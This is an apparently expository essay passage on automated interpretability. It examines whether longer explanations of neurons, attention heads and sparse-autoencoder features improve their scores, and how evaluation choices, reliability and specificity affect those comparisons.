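In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng do keep data back for testing. They explain a neuron with a list of concepts, each with a weight, and predict its activation on an image x as

s(x) = w₁P(c₁ | x) + w₂P(c₂ | x) + … ,

where P(c | x) is the probability that concept c is present in the image. One neuron in the image network ResNet-50 has the explanation 2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47. An image that certainly contains a lobster and no instrument gets a prediction of 2.92, one with only a trumpet gets 1.77, and one with neither gets 0.47. A formula joining the two concepts with OR would treat the lobster and the trumpet alike.

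"Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons" argues that explanations should cover all of a neuron's activations because the highest ones account for little of its effect. The experiment set neurons in ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the network's answers changed. The 0.2% of images on which a neuron was most active accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the most active half accounted for 77%.

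Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70% of the images, use another 10% to decide how many concepts to keep, up to ten, and compute the final simulation scores on the remaining 20%. For these scores, an image model called SigLIP estimates how likely each concept is to be present. They compare their lists with several earlier methods, including CLIP-Dissect, which gives each neuron a single concept. The table gives averages for the second-to-last layer of five image networks, using the version of their method in which a smaller SigLIP model also supplies the concept probabilities used to write the list.

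| Network | Concepts per list | Correlation, weighted list | Correlation, single concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.7 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| VGG-16 | 6.1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| ViT-L/32 | 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

The weighted lists score at least twice as high as the single concepts in every network. Much of the gain must come from something other than length, because the ViT-B/16 lists average fewer than two concepts and still double the correlation. That part of the gain probably comes from choosing the concepts to match the whole range of activations, whereas CLIP-Dissect uses only the strongest.

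The networks with the longest lists also have the highest scores, but this doesn't show that length causes accuracy. The method adds a concept only when it helps enough, so a neuron gets a long list only when several concepts each help explain it. Oikarinen and Weng think neurons in the two ViT networks tend to be either very easy or almost impossible to explain, and both kinds get short lists.

One of their side experiments is a cleaner test. For the same neurons in ResNet-50, they fixed the length at four concepts and then at five. The held-out correlation rose from 0.355 to 0.377, or from 0.296 to 0.314 when they used the dataset's own labels instead of SigLIP's estimates. The gain of about 0.02 is small, but unlike the gains in IoU it can't be the result of fitting, because the held-out images played no part in writing the explanations. It is about half of what they gained by letting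 the method choose from 8,438 concepts instead of the 1,000 categories that the network was trained to recognise (0.338 to 0.377).

Some of the accuracy depends on which model reads the list. When Oikarinen and Weng replaced the SigLIP simulator with a model from a different family, the ResNet-50 score fell from 0.38 to 0.30. The replacement is weaker, but scores for the SigLIP lists fell more than those for any other explanations, so part of their advantage came from using two closely related models to write and read them.

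Oikarinen and Weng also put the predictions into the network in place of the neuron's real activations. The score is 1 if the network behaves exactly as before and 0 if the predictions are no better than always using the neuron's average. The weighted lists scored 0.07, and the earlier methods scored about 0.02 or less. Oikarinen and Weng found that this score grows roughly with the square of the correlation, so an explanation with a correlation of 0.38 still misses nearly all of what the neuron contributes. They believe much of the difficulty is that these neurons have no simple explanation.

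### Programs for attention heads

The largest test so far gives little sign that programs gain from length, although they should be able to gain the most because they can be as long and detailed as their authors like. Hayes and colleagues generated fewer than 4,000 candidate programs, for about $150, and kept one for each of the 1,664 heads in four language models: GPT-2, TinyLlama, Llama-3B and BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions. The model that wrote the programs was given only the largest 2.5% of each head's weights, and all the texts, including the held-out ones, were simple children's stories.

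The best programs reach a similarity (graded IoU) of up to 99% on the easiest heads. The paper reports average similarities of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, although an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. Similarity is lower for BERT, and a substantial fraction of all the heads are below 60%.

A simple program can reach a similarity of 99%. If a head always puts a share w of each token's attention on the first token, a program that puts all of it there has an IoU of w/(2 − w), which is 0.99 when w is 0.995. The same arithmetic applies to a head that makes each token attend to itself, and the head that Hayes and colleagues use to illustrate their prompt does almost exactly that on the sentence they show.

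Tailoring a program to its head didn't help either. Hayes and colleagues ran every program on every head. For 96% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, the best program was one they had generated for a different head. Switching to the best program raised the average IoU from 0.46 to 0.61 in GPT-2 and from 0.28 to 0.67 in TinyLlama. General programs that fit many heads did better, perhaps because the program-writing model included details that were true of the few sentences it was shown but not of the head in general.

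Replacing the real heads with programs is a stricter test than measuring how similar the two are. Hayes and colleagues replaced heads in order, starting with those their programs matched best. They could replace 30 to 40% of all heads without significantly lowering the models' scores on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by as little as 16% on average.

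Some heads can also be deleted without much harm, so the programs should be compared with deleting the same heads. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion did about as well as the programs in GPT-2 until half of the heads were gone, and in TinyLlama until a third were. For these two models, the figure of 30 to 40% therefore mostly reflects how many heads they can do without on these questions. On perplexity, a more sensitive measure, programs beat deletion at every fraction of heads replaced in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama only after about a quarter had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues think the first heads they replaced were largely ones that send most of their attention to a single token and contribute little. Even so, when they gave heads programs of the wrong type, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5 to 10% of heads.

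Hayes and colleagues didn't measure how accuracy changes with program length. They remark that many of the high-scoring programs are simple, which fits the findings above, since the heads that are easy to match need only a line or two of logic. Any gain from longer programs would have to appear on the heads that score below 60%, and on BERT. Hayes and colleagues expect those heads to need more varied and more complex programs, revised several times instead of once.

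## What longer written labels gain

Researchers can't set the length of a label as exactly as the length of a formula. They ask the explainer model for a number of words or sentences, and it may write more or fewer. A label's score depends partly on whether the model that reads it can use the extra detail. Two papers from 2026 varied the requested length, and in both, longer labels scored slightly better on at least one test.

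### Budgets of 15, 30 and 60 words

Zhang and Wang score labels with a ranking task. For each feature, they sort texts into three groups by low, medium or high activation. For each question, the judging model receives the label and one text from each group, and has to put the three texts in order of activation. An answer counts only if the whole order is right, so random guessing scores about 17% (one in six).

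Details that make no difference to a detection score can improve the score on this task. Suppose an invented feature fires strongly on reports of floods, weakly on reports of drizzle and hardly at all on recipes. With the label "wet weather", the judge can rank the recipe last but has to guess the order of the other two, so it gets the full order right half the time. If the label adds "strongest for floods, weak for drizzle", the judge can get the order right every time. Both labels would get a perfect score on a detection test that mixes these weather reports with recipes.

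For each of 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct label with one that reversed its descriptions of high and medium activation. The correct label scored higher on the ranking task for all 80 features. On tests that measure only whether the feature fires, such as detection and fuzzing, it scored higher for at most 22.

To test length, Zhang and Wang labelled 2,240 features from 28 SAEs with budgets of 15, 30 and 60 words.

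| Word budget | Average length of the labels | Questions ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 words | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 words | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 words | 60.2% |

The explainer didn't follow the budgets closely. It went over the 15-word budget by 8 words on average and used little more than half of the 60-word budget, so a budget four times as large produced labels only 54% longer. The test therefore compares labels of about 23 words with labels of about 36. It doesn't show whether five words would have been enough or whether 200 would have helped.

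Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for 12.5 extra words, or about a quarter of a point per word. The second increase in length added 1.3 points, almost as much as the first (1.6 points), so accuracy was probably still rising at 36 words. The rise is unlikely to be noise alone. Each feature's accuracy lies between 0 and 100%, so the standard deviation across features can't be much more than 50 points. With 2,240 features, the standard error of each average is then at most about 1 point, if we treat the features as independent.

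The gain is still small. The judge got 42.7% of the questions wrong with the shortest labels and 39.8% with the longest. The choice of SAE makes a bigger difference. Across the seven types of SAE in Zhang and Wang's main results, average accuracy ranged from about 58% to about 69%, although some of that spread may come from the language models the SAEs were trained on.

### Whether dominant features need longer labels

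Zhang and Wang ran the length test to check another of their findings, about the features that contribute most to an SAE's output. They define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation. If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They then average each feature's dominance over inputs and call the quarter of features with the highest averages Q1.

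Labels were less accurate for Q1 features than for the rest. Across all the SAEs evaluated, the judge ranked 61.8% of questions correctly for Q1 features and 64.1% for the others, and accuracy was lower for Q1 features in 65% of the SAEs. Zhang and Wang conclude that the most dominant features are less likely to stand for a single concept.

Dominant features might instead stand for single concepts that take more words to describe. In that case, longer labels should help Q1 features most, and the gap should shrink as the budget grows. The gap persisted with the longer budgets, so a shortage of words probably isn't the main cause. This evidence is modest because the labels grew by only 12 words. If a dominant feature combined ten unrelated concepts, 36 words might be too few to describe them all.

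### A cap of ten words

A second test of length comes from a study of how much scores depend on how the scoring is run. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared two explainers, Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini tends to write longer labels, which could have confounded the comparison, so the researchers repeated it with a prompt that asked both models for at most ten words instead of the usual one or two sentences.

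The study used about 250 features from each of two language models: Pythia-160M, a small research model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. Each explainer received the ten texts on which a feature fired most strongly, and Gemini Flash scored all the labels.

The paper's main text and chart caption differ on the effect of the ten-word cap on labels. According to the text, the cap lowered both simulation and detection scores on Apertus-8B, for both explainers, and had minimal effect on Pythia-160M. According to the caption, it lowered simulation scores but had minimal effect on detection and fuzzing. In both accounts, shorter labels lowered simulation scores, at least on Apertus-8B. The paper has no table of results for the ten-word labels, so it is unclear whether detection scores also fell.

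Losing detail would probably hurt simulation scores most, because simulation depends on how strongly a feature fires and not just on whether it does. Fuzzing scores had little room to fall, because the average was always between 0.51 and 0.58 in the experiments without the cap, and guessing scores 0.5.

Average detection scores were also low, at 0.60 to 0.70. The prompt may be partly responsible. It instructs the judge to decide which texts have the feature, but then to decide whether each sentence is "correctly labeled", an instruction from the fuzzing test that makes little sense for detection. Unclear instructions make it harder for a judge to use a more detailed label.

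Without the cap, GPT-4o-mini, the wordier explainer, did slightly better on simulation. Its labels averaged 0.709 on Apertus-8B and 0.753 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.672 and 0.740 for Gemini Flash. On detection, it scored 0.006 higher than Gemini Flash on Apertus-8B and 0.006 lower on Pythia-160M. These differences don't isolate the effect of length, since one model may be better at spotting what the texts have in common.

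### Very short labels and Occam's razor

Very short labels can score well when features stand for broad topics. O'Neill, Ye and colleagues (2024) asked for labels of one to eight words in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on embeddings of the abstracts of more than 420,000 astronomy and computer science papers. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a whole text.

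Their prompt takes GPT-4o through four steps:

1. List the topics shared by the five abstracts that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Rule out any topic that also appears in a sample of abstracts that don't activate it.
3. Decide which concept activates the feature, using Occam's razor, "as long as it fits the provided evidence".
4. Summarise the concept in one to eight words.

A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then read the label and rated its confidence that the feature would fire on each of six new abstracts, three of which did activate it. The median correlation between these ratings and whether the feature fired was between 0.85 and 0.98 for the astronomy SAEs and between 0.65 and 0.71 for the computer science ones. One feature that scored almost perfectly has the three-word label "Cosmic Microwave Background". But six abstracts are a small test, and the three that did not activate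 the feature were picked at random, so most were probably on an obviously different topic.

O'Neill and colleagues report that performance "significantly increased" when the prompt included an instruction to use Occam's razor, which they describe as selecting the simplest feature at the right level of granularity. They give no figures for the increase and don't compare labels of different lengths.

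The instruction to prefer simple concepts applies to the third step, where GPT-4o chooses a concept, and the word limit applies to the fourth. The instruction changes what the label claims, but it may have left the length much the same. For example, "binary stars" and "dwarf galaxies" are equally short, but one of them may fit the evidence better. This result is therefore not evidence that shorter labels score better.

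A preference for simple concepts could help because the explainer is given only five activating abstracts, which will share some details by chance. If all five happen to use data from the same telescope, a label that includes every shared detail will mention the telescope and wrongly exclude other abstracts on the topic. The programs tailored to single attention heads may have had the same problem.

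Another of their experiments works as a small, accidental test of length. The astronomy SAEs had some features about machine learning. O'Neill and colleagues matched eight of these with the most similar features in the computer science SAEs, then scored each astronomy feature using its match's label. Seven of the eight borrowed labels were longer than the originals. Four of the eight were:

| Original label | Borrowed label | Change in correlation |
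|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Processes | Gaussian Processes in Machine Learning | +0.03 |
| Regression analysis | Regression techniques and applications | −0.01 |
| Deep learning | CNNs and Applications | −0.17 |
| Automation and Machine Learning | Automation in computational processes | −0.47 |

No borrowed label raised the correlation by more than 0.03. The correlation fell most with the only borrowed label that wasn't longer than the original, and that label left out machine learning. Phrases such as "and applications" lengthen a label without giving the judge useful information. Eight features are too few to settle much, but any test of length faces the difficulty that a longer label helps only if the extra words add information.

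### Why the effect is hard to measure

Other factors that affect the score can easily obscure a gain of two or three points. Van der Ben and colleagues varied one part of the procedure at a time, using four text corpora, five random draws of example texts from one corpus, two explainers, three paraphrases of each label and three types of SAE. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each part.

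| Source of variation | Detection, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 60% | 38% | 46% |
| Draw of examples | 20% | 50% | 17% |
| Explainer | 11% | 5% | 9% |
| Wording of the label | 8% | 4% | 13% |
| Type of SAE | 1% | 2% | 15% |

The percentages are approximate, and the paper's main text gives somewhat different ones. In every case, the four choices about procedure together account for more of the variation than the type of SAE does, although for detection on Apertus-8B the type of SAE accounts for more than the explainer. Making a label longer changes only the label, so it is most comparable to using a new explainer or a new wording. Those two sources account for 9% to 22% of the variation in the table, and most of the rest comes from the choice of texts.

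Van der Ben and colleagues measure reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = (variance between features) / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the researcher changes something that shouldn't matter, such as which examples are drawn. Suppose feature A scores 0.8 on two draws and feature B scores 0.6 on both. All of the variance is between features, and the ICC is 1. If A instead scores 0.8 and then 0.6, while B scores 0.6 and then 0.8, the scores don't consistently show which feature has the better label, and the ICC is zero or below. (Estimates can be negative when one feature's scores differ from each other more than chance would predict.) By the convention they use, an ICC of at least 0.75 is good and one below 0.5 is poor.

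On Apertus-8B, detection scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.93 across paraphrases of the labels, 0.85 across explainers and 0.07 across draws of examples. Simulation scores had an ICC of 0.93 across paraphrases and −0.05 across draws. Both scores are therefore fairly stable when only the label's wording changes, but nearly useless for comparing features when the examples change. Fuzzing was unreliable even across paraphrases, with an ICC of 0.27. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, so the paraphrase figures may be too high.

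One feature of Pythia-160M received the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", on three draws, with simulation scores of 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. If a researcher had given this feature a short label on the third draw and a long one on the second, the long label would have seemed far better, even if its extra words had added nothing.

The mean simulation score over 239 features of Pythia-160M also varied, from −0.12 on one draw to 0.52 on another. Differences between individual features' examples should mostly cancel out over so many features, so something that affects a whole draw at once is probably responsible. The five draws even rank in the same order on Apertus-8B. The prompt may also add noise. The paper describes the score as a correlation across tokens, but the prompt asks for one prediction per text, and a correlation over a few texts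 would vary a lot by chance.

One reason the choice of corpus affects the scores is that features can behave differently in different kinds of text. For one feature of Apertus-8B, the explainer produced a label about titles and headings from general web text, one about the passive voice from Wikipedia, and one about assembly language from computer code. If all three are partly right, a label that works everywhere has to mention all three patterns and will be longer. A test on a single corpus could then make a short label look sufficient. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor reliability even between two corpora of general web text, so differences between kinds of text can't be the whole explanation.

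The judging model can also hide a difference between labels. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 write labels for 50 features, and both sets got similar scores when GPT-3.5 was the judge. They conclude that the hard part may be predicting activations rather than writing labels. If so, longer labels might improve scores only when the judge is a strong model.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

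A decisive experiment would label each feature at several lengths and keep everything else the same, including the explainer, the examples it sees, the judge and the test texts. Keeping the texts fixed makes the comparison much more sensitive. If a feature's score has standard deviation σ, the difference between its scores under two conditions has a variance of about 2σ²(1 − ICC). By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an average difference of d then takes about

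n = 16σ²(1 − ICC)/d²

features, where "detecting" means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For detection on Apertus-8B, σ is about 0.05. To detect a difference of 0.01, a researcher would need about 60 features with an ICC of 0.85, the figure for changing the explainer. With an ICC of 0.07, the figure for changing the draw, it would take about 370. The result from one fixed set of texts might not hold for others, so the researcher should repeat the whole comparison on several draws and corpora, each time using the same texts for every length.

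The lengths should be far apart, for example 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 words. Since explainers don't keep to word limits, the researcher should count the words and ask again when a label falls outside its range. A limit can also lower scores, either because the explainer writes worse labels under it or because the label is too short to hold what the explainer found. To tell which, the researcher could start with one long label for each feature, shorten it in stages, and compare the results with labels that the explainer wrote short from the start.

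Paraphrasing the labels would show how much the score varies when only the wording changes. In van der Ben and colleagues' data, the average simulation score on Pythia-160M fell from 0.670 for the original labels to between 0.634 and 0.649 for paraphrases. A gain of 0.03 from longer labels could therefore come from the wording. Another useful control would be to pad the short labels with words that add no information. If the padded labels score as well as the long ones, the extra information isn't what helps.

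The features should be a random sample. Writing longer labels only for the features whose short labels scored badly would save money, but many of those scores would have improved anyway. With an ICC of 0.07, a feature that scores 0.10 below average on one draw will on average score only about 0.007 below it on the next, with the same label. If the researcher lengthened the label between draws, nearly all of that recovery would look like a benefit of length.

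Finally, the test should use ranking or simulation as well as detection, so that useful detail can raise a label's score, and its judge should be strong enough to use that detail. None of this would take much compute or time. Van der Ben and colleagues ran all their experiments on Pythia-160M with about 24,000 language model calls in roughly 24 hours.

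## Length and specificity are different things

A label is specific to the extent that it excludes inputs that don't activate the component. Extra words can raise specificity, lower it or leave it unchanged. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, illustrates this in a 2024 post about labelling SAE features, using an example from Gao and colleagues. A feature fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because the feature doesn't fire on most uses of the word. "The word 'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it excludes "won't stop". The accurate label, "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", is only two words longer than the narrow one.

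### Five labels for one feature

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 texts in a million contain the word "stop". The feature fires on 100 of them, 60 with "don't stop" and 40 with "won't stop". The broad label is wrong about only 900 texts in the million, so it is 99.9% accurate. But the feature doesn't fire on 90% of the texts the label picks out.

EleutherAI's detection test uses 50 activating texts, spread evenly over ten levels of activation, and 20 silent texts drawn at random. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on activating texts and its accuracy on silent texts. In the invented example, 20 random silent texts would include no "stop" about 98% of the time, so the broad label would usually get a perfect score.

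A near miss is a silent text that resembles the texts on which the component fires, such as one that says "please stop". If all 20 silent texts contain "stop", a judge using the broad label gets them all wrong and scores 50%, the same as if it always answered "yes".

The table shows the expected scores of five labels when a judge applies each label literally, assuming that 2% of random silent texts fit the 15-word label.

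| Label | Words | Random silent texts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | 3 | 100% | 50% |
| The word "stop" after "don't" | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| The word "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Verbs and phrases about stopping, ending, pausing or preventing something, often in commands or warnings | 15 | 99% | 50% |
| The word "stop" when the word directly before it is "don't" or "won't", and not when it follows "can't" or "please" | 21 | 100% | 100% |

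The 3-word and 7-word labels are both short, but only the 7-word one is specific. The 15-word label is long but even vaguer than the 3-word one. The 21-word label is long and specific, but its last eight words rule out no additional texts.

With random silent texts, the 3-word label ties with the accurate one and beats the narrow one by 20 points. A researcher who ran only this test could conclude that detail is useless or even harmful.

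Vague labels turn up in practice too. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature with the published label "web development instructions". Texts that a model wrote from this label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to the programming language Dart. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label is true of the texts that activate the feature, but it also covers a huge number of texts that don't. A more specific label, "the word 'Hates' in film titles", is only a few words longer. Both cases were chosen to showcase a new method, so they don't show how common the problem is.

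Labels that are both long and vague are often lists. The rating prompt in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tells the model to be conservative about labels such as "things" or "important words" and about "broad comma lists", and to accept a list only if its terms describe one shared property. EleutherAI found that giving the explainer more information, or having it reason step by step, didn't significantly improve scores. The explainer tended to pick up on irrelevant details and write vague labels.

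Writing labels in a stricter language is one way to avoid padding. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) proposes this on the grounds that current methods often produce "overly verbose or inconsistent" descriptions. An ordinary regular expression, the pattern language programmers use to search text, can express the whole "stop" pattern in 18 characters, as `(don't|won't) stop`. It couldn't recognise a film title, though, so a structured language also needs a way to refer to meaning.

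### Where near misses come from

EleutherAI calls random texts that don't activate a feature "a weak signal for precision". It expects the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific, because a random text is less likely to come close to activating a narrower feature. In 2026, Van der Ben and colleagues still tested each label on 10 random sentences that didn't activate the feature.

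EleutherAI tried using texts that activate similar features as near misses, because SAE features with similar directions often respond to related things. For example, a larger SAE may split one broad feature into several narrow ones. But two similar features can also fire on the same text, in which case the text isn't a counterexample. EleutherAI hadn't dealt with this problem thoroughly, so it put the results in an appendix.

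Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose silent sentences by similarity instead. They argue that automatically written labels tend to be too broad, and report that similar silent sentences are more effective at showing that a label is wrong. The "stop" example would lead us to expect this, since random text doesn't lower a vague label's score. They also report that testing with similar sentences reveals biases in existing interpretability methods.

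A test made up only of near misses doesn't show how a label does on ordinary text, and its score depends on how near the misses are. In the table, the 3-word and 15-word labels both score 50% on near misses, although the 15-word label would wrongly pick out about 20 times as many texts in the full million. Testing on both kinds of silent text and reporting the scores separately would show this difference.

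Another way to expose a vague label is to have a model write texts from it and check whether they activate the feature. EleutherAI did this for 300 labels and found that a significant fraction produced no activating sentences, although this may be partly due to the model that wrote them. The test catches labels that are too broad but not those that are too narrow. If a feature activates on "stop" after either "don't" or "won't", every sentence written from the label "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" would activate it, and the test would not show that the label leaves out "won't stop".

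### Why simulation scoring favours recall

EleutherAI argues that simulation scoring favours recall, because a simulator given a broad label could mark "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) likewise say in *FADE* that simulation tends to favour broad, high-level explanations.

The correlation itself doesn't prefer recall to precision. If a feature is either on or off, and is off on nearly all tokens, the correlation is approximately

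√(precision × recall),

which treats the two alike. The bias comes from the choice of texts. Suppose the test texts contain five tokens on which the "stop" feature fires, three after "don't" and two after "won't", and no other "stop". The broad label has a precision and recall of 1 on these texts, so it scores 1. The narrow label has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, so it scores 0.77.

The broad label would score lower than the narrow one only if the test texts included at least four uses of "stop" on which the feature doesn't fire. Texts picked because the feature fires on them may not contain that many. Over the million invented texts, 1,000 of which contain "stop" once each, the broad label would score 0.32 and the narrow label would still score 0.77.

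### What FADE measures separately

Puri and colleagues think a single score can't show what is wrong with a label, so FADE uses four scores. A language model does the writing and rating for all four.

- Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to produce activating texts. A model writes texts from the label, and FADE compares the activations on them with those on random texts. The score is |2P − 1|, where P is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more than the random one. If that happens in 90% of pairs, clarity is 0.8.
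- Responsiveness applies the same formula to natural texts, sampled from high and low activation levels. The model rates how clearly each text expresses the label's concept, and FADE drops the ambiguous ones. Responsiveness is high if texts with the concept activate the feature more than texts without it.
- Purity uses the same rated texts to measure whether strong activations occur only on the concept. The score is average precision, which is high if the texts with the strongest activations nearly all express the concept.
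- Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the model's output. FADE amplifies, reverses or switches off the feature while the model writes, and records how often the concept appears. If it appears in 10% of outputs with the feature switched off and in 55% at the best setting, faithfulness is (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.5.

Puri and colleagues discuss a feature that is labeled "belt" but fires on the expression "under someone's belt". Its responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate it do mention a belt, but its clarity is low because texts written from the label don't activate it much. Responsiveness can miss that the label is too broad, as can a detection test that uses random non-activating texts. If the sample contains few texts about leather belts, the feature's failure to activate on them hardly affects the score.

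Purity can be confusing because it reverses the roles in EleutherAI's account. EleutherAI treats the label as a classifier that predicts when the feature fires, so low precision means the label is too broad. Puri and colleagues treat the feature as a classifier that detects the concept, so its precision is low when it fires on texts without the concept, which means the label has left something out. The label for another of their features captures the main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds to other things. A label that is too broad can also lower purity if the sample includes enough texts that fit the label but don't make the feature fire.

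Puri and colleagues also tested whether simulation scores would be enough. They randomly sampled about 1,000 components from one layer of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, with labels that other researchers had written using an explainer trained to get high simulation scores. The labels for the 10% of components with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness than those for the whole sample, and they were worse on purity. Puri and colleagues' own labels for the same components had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. So a label can score well on simulation and still miss much of what makes the component fire.

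### Components that respond to several concepts

FADE doesn't penalise a component for responding to several unrelated concepts, as long as the label describes all of them. Omitting any of them lowers recall, and replacing them with one vague phrase lowers precision. If a neuron in an image network responds to both dog faces and cupcakes, for example, "dog faces and cupcakes" is a more accurate label than "dog faces" or "round things".

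Ma and colleagues criticise existing labels for ignoring this. Their labels are structured into separate parts, and their explainer revises them repeatedly using a tree-based search. They report that both changes improve label quality. *SAGE* (2025) similarly criticises methods that write a label in one pass. It has a model propose several explanations for a feature, test each on the SAE and refine them.

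Labels that are too narrow can look good on a test of specificity. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) uses one model to generate texts that activate a given feature, and an explainer to write a label from those texts. In a test on 512 SAE features, these labels matched only 38% of held-out activating texts, compared with 71% for labels written from a different source of examples, but they also wrongly matched fewer of the texts that did not activate the feature. The generated texts may have covered only part of what activates each feature.

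A label can also be too broad and too narrow at once. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied features that seem to represent reasoning. They found that some texts without reasoning activated these features, while some paraphrases of reasoning did not. Adding words to the label "reasoning" wouldn't fix this unless somebody knew what the features were responding to.

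### Marking down phrases that fit any neuron

People also write vague labels. For *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) had three people describe each of about 20,000 neurons in image networks, based on the 15 images that activated the neuron most strongly. Many descriptions were "accurate, but generic". For example, people described a neuron that responds to text on screens as just "text".

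Their method, MILAN, therefore doesn't choose the description that a person would be most likely to write. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how likely a description is for this neuron with how likely it is for any neuron:

PMI(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d).

Here d is the description and E is the set of image regions that activate the neuron. MILAN uses an image captioning model to estimate p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe those regions as d. It uses a language model trained on the human descriptions to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron.

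PMI on its own tends to produce awkward phrases, because it discourages common words like "the". Hernandez and colleagues reduce the weight of the second term:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2.

MILAN uses the captioning model to find 50 likely descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. The table uses base-2 logarithms and invented probabilities for the neuron that responds to text on screens.

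| Description | p(d \| E) | p(d) | PMI (bits) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| Text | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.0 | −1.7 |
| Text in pictures | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.0 | −3.5 |
| Text on screens | 0.10 | 0.002 | 5.6 | −1.5 |
| Text on phone screens | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6.6 | −4.0 |

A captioning model alone would choose "text", which has the highest p(d | E). "Similar objects" is almost as likely, but it would fit nearly any neuron, so its PMI is zero. PMI is highest for "text on phone screens", which is too narrow but scores high because people rarely write it. The weighted score is highest for "text on screens".

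The weighted score also determines when adding a phrase to a description raises its score. Suppose the phrase makes the description a times less likely for this neuron and b times less likely for neurons in general. The score rises only if log b is more than five times log a, or equivalently b > a⁵. Adding "on screens" to "text" makes the description 2 times less likely for this neuron and 50 times less likely in general, so the score rises, because 50 is more than 2⁵ = 32. Adding "in pictures" instead makes it 5 times less likely in both cases, so the score falls.

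Using PMI made MILAN's labels match human descriptions of held-out neurons more closely. The average BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, rose in all four networks tested, from a range of 0.27–0.34 to 0.31–0.38. This is at best indirect evidence that the labels became more specific, because the human descriptions were often too generic themselves.

Of two older methods in the same comparison, Mu and Andreas's logical formulas scored between 0.01 and 0.03, while a method that gives each neuron a single concept scored between 0.21 and 0.25. Hernandez and colleagues think the formulas did worse partly because they are complex, which makes them less precise, and partly because they draw on a smaller vocabulary. A longer explanation can therefore match people's descriptions much less closely than a single concept.

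MILAN has no test for near misses because it compares a neuron's images with what people write about other neurons, but doesn't use images that don't activate the neuron. It still produces vague labels, such as "similar color patterns", for concepts that weren't in its training data.

### Which words are worth adding

Extra words can improve a label by excluding inputs or by adding them. A qualifier such as "after 'don't'" raises specificity if the component doesn't fire on the excluded inputs, and an alternative such as "or 'won't'" raises recall if the component fires on the added inputs. The label gets worse if a qualifier excludes inputs on which the component fires or an alternative adds inputs on which it doesn't. Words that neither exclude nor add inputs, such as "in pictures" or the last eight words of the 21-word label, only make the label longer.

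A researcher can check whether a phrase is padding by deleting it and having the judge answer again on the same activating texts and near misses. If the answers stay the same, either the phrase is padding for that judge or none of the test texts depend on it.

Padding may partly explain why longer word budgets helped so little in Zhang and Wang's test. An explainer that has to fill 60 words may add qualifiers that make no difference on any test text, or a list of loosely related topics. Asking it for the closest inputs that don't activate the component would be a more direct way to get useful detail than asking for more words.

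## Penalties that keep explanations short

Removing padding from an explanation doesn't reduce its accuracy, but cutting further usually does. A search that maximises accuracy alone will accept any extra length that improves accuracy, however slightly. Most researchers therefore limit length by capping it, asking for short explanations, stopping when gains become small, penalising each unit of length, or treating longer explanations as less probable.

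### Caps and word limits

Mu and Andreas cap the number of concepts in a formula. They chose ten for the image network because IoU rose little beyond that, and they cite an earlier finding that few neurons detect more than ten concepts. In the language network, IoU was still rising past 30 concepts, yet the examples they print have five, and their image examples have three "for clarity". So they chose the caps partly to make the formulas easier to read.

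A cap on formula length also saves computing time, because with 1,105 concepts and three ways to join them, each extra concept multiplies the number of possible formulas by about 3,300. La Rosa and Gilpin's 2025 algorithm is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, but only among formulas up to a fixed length.

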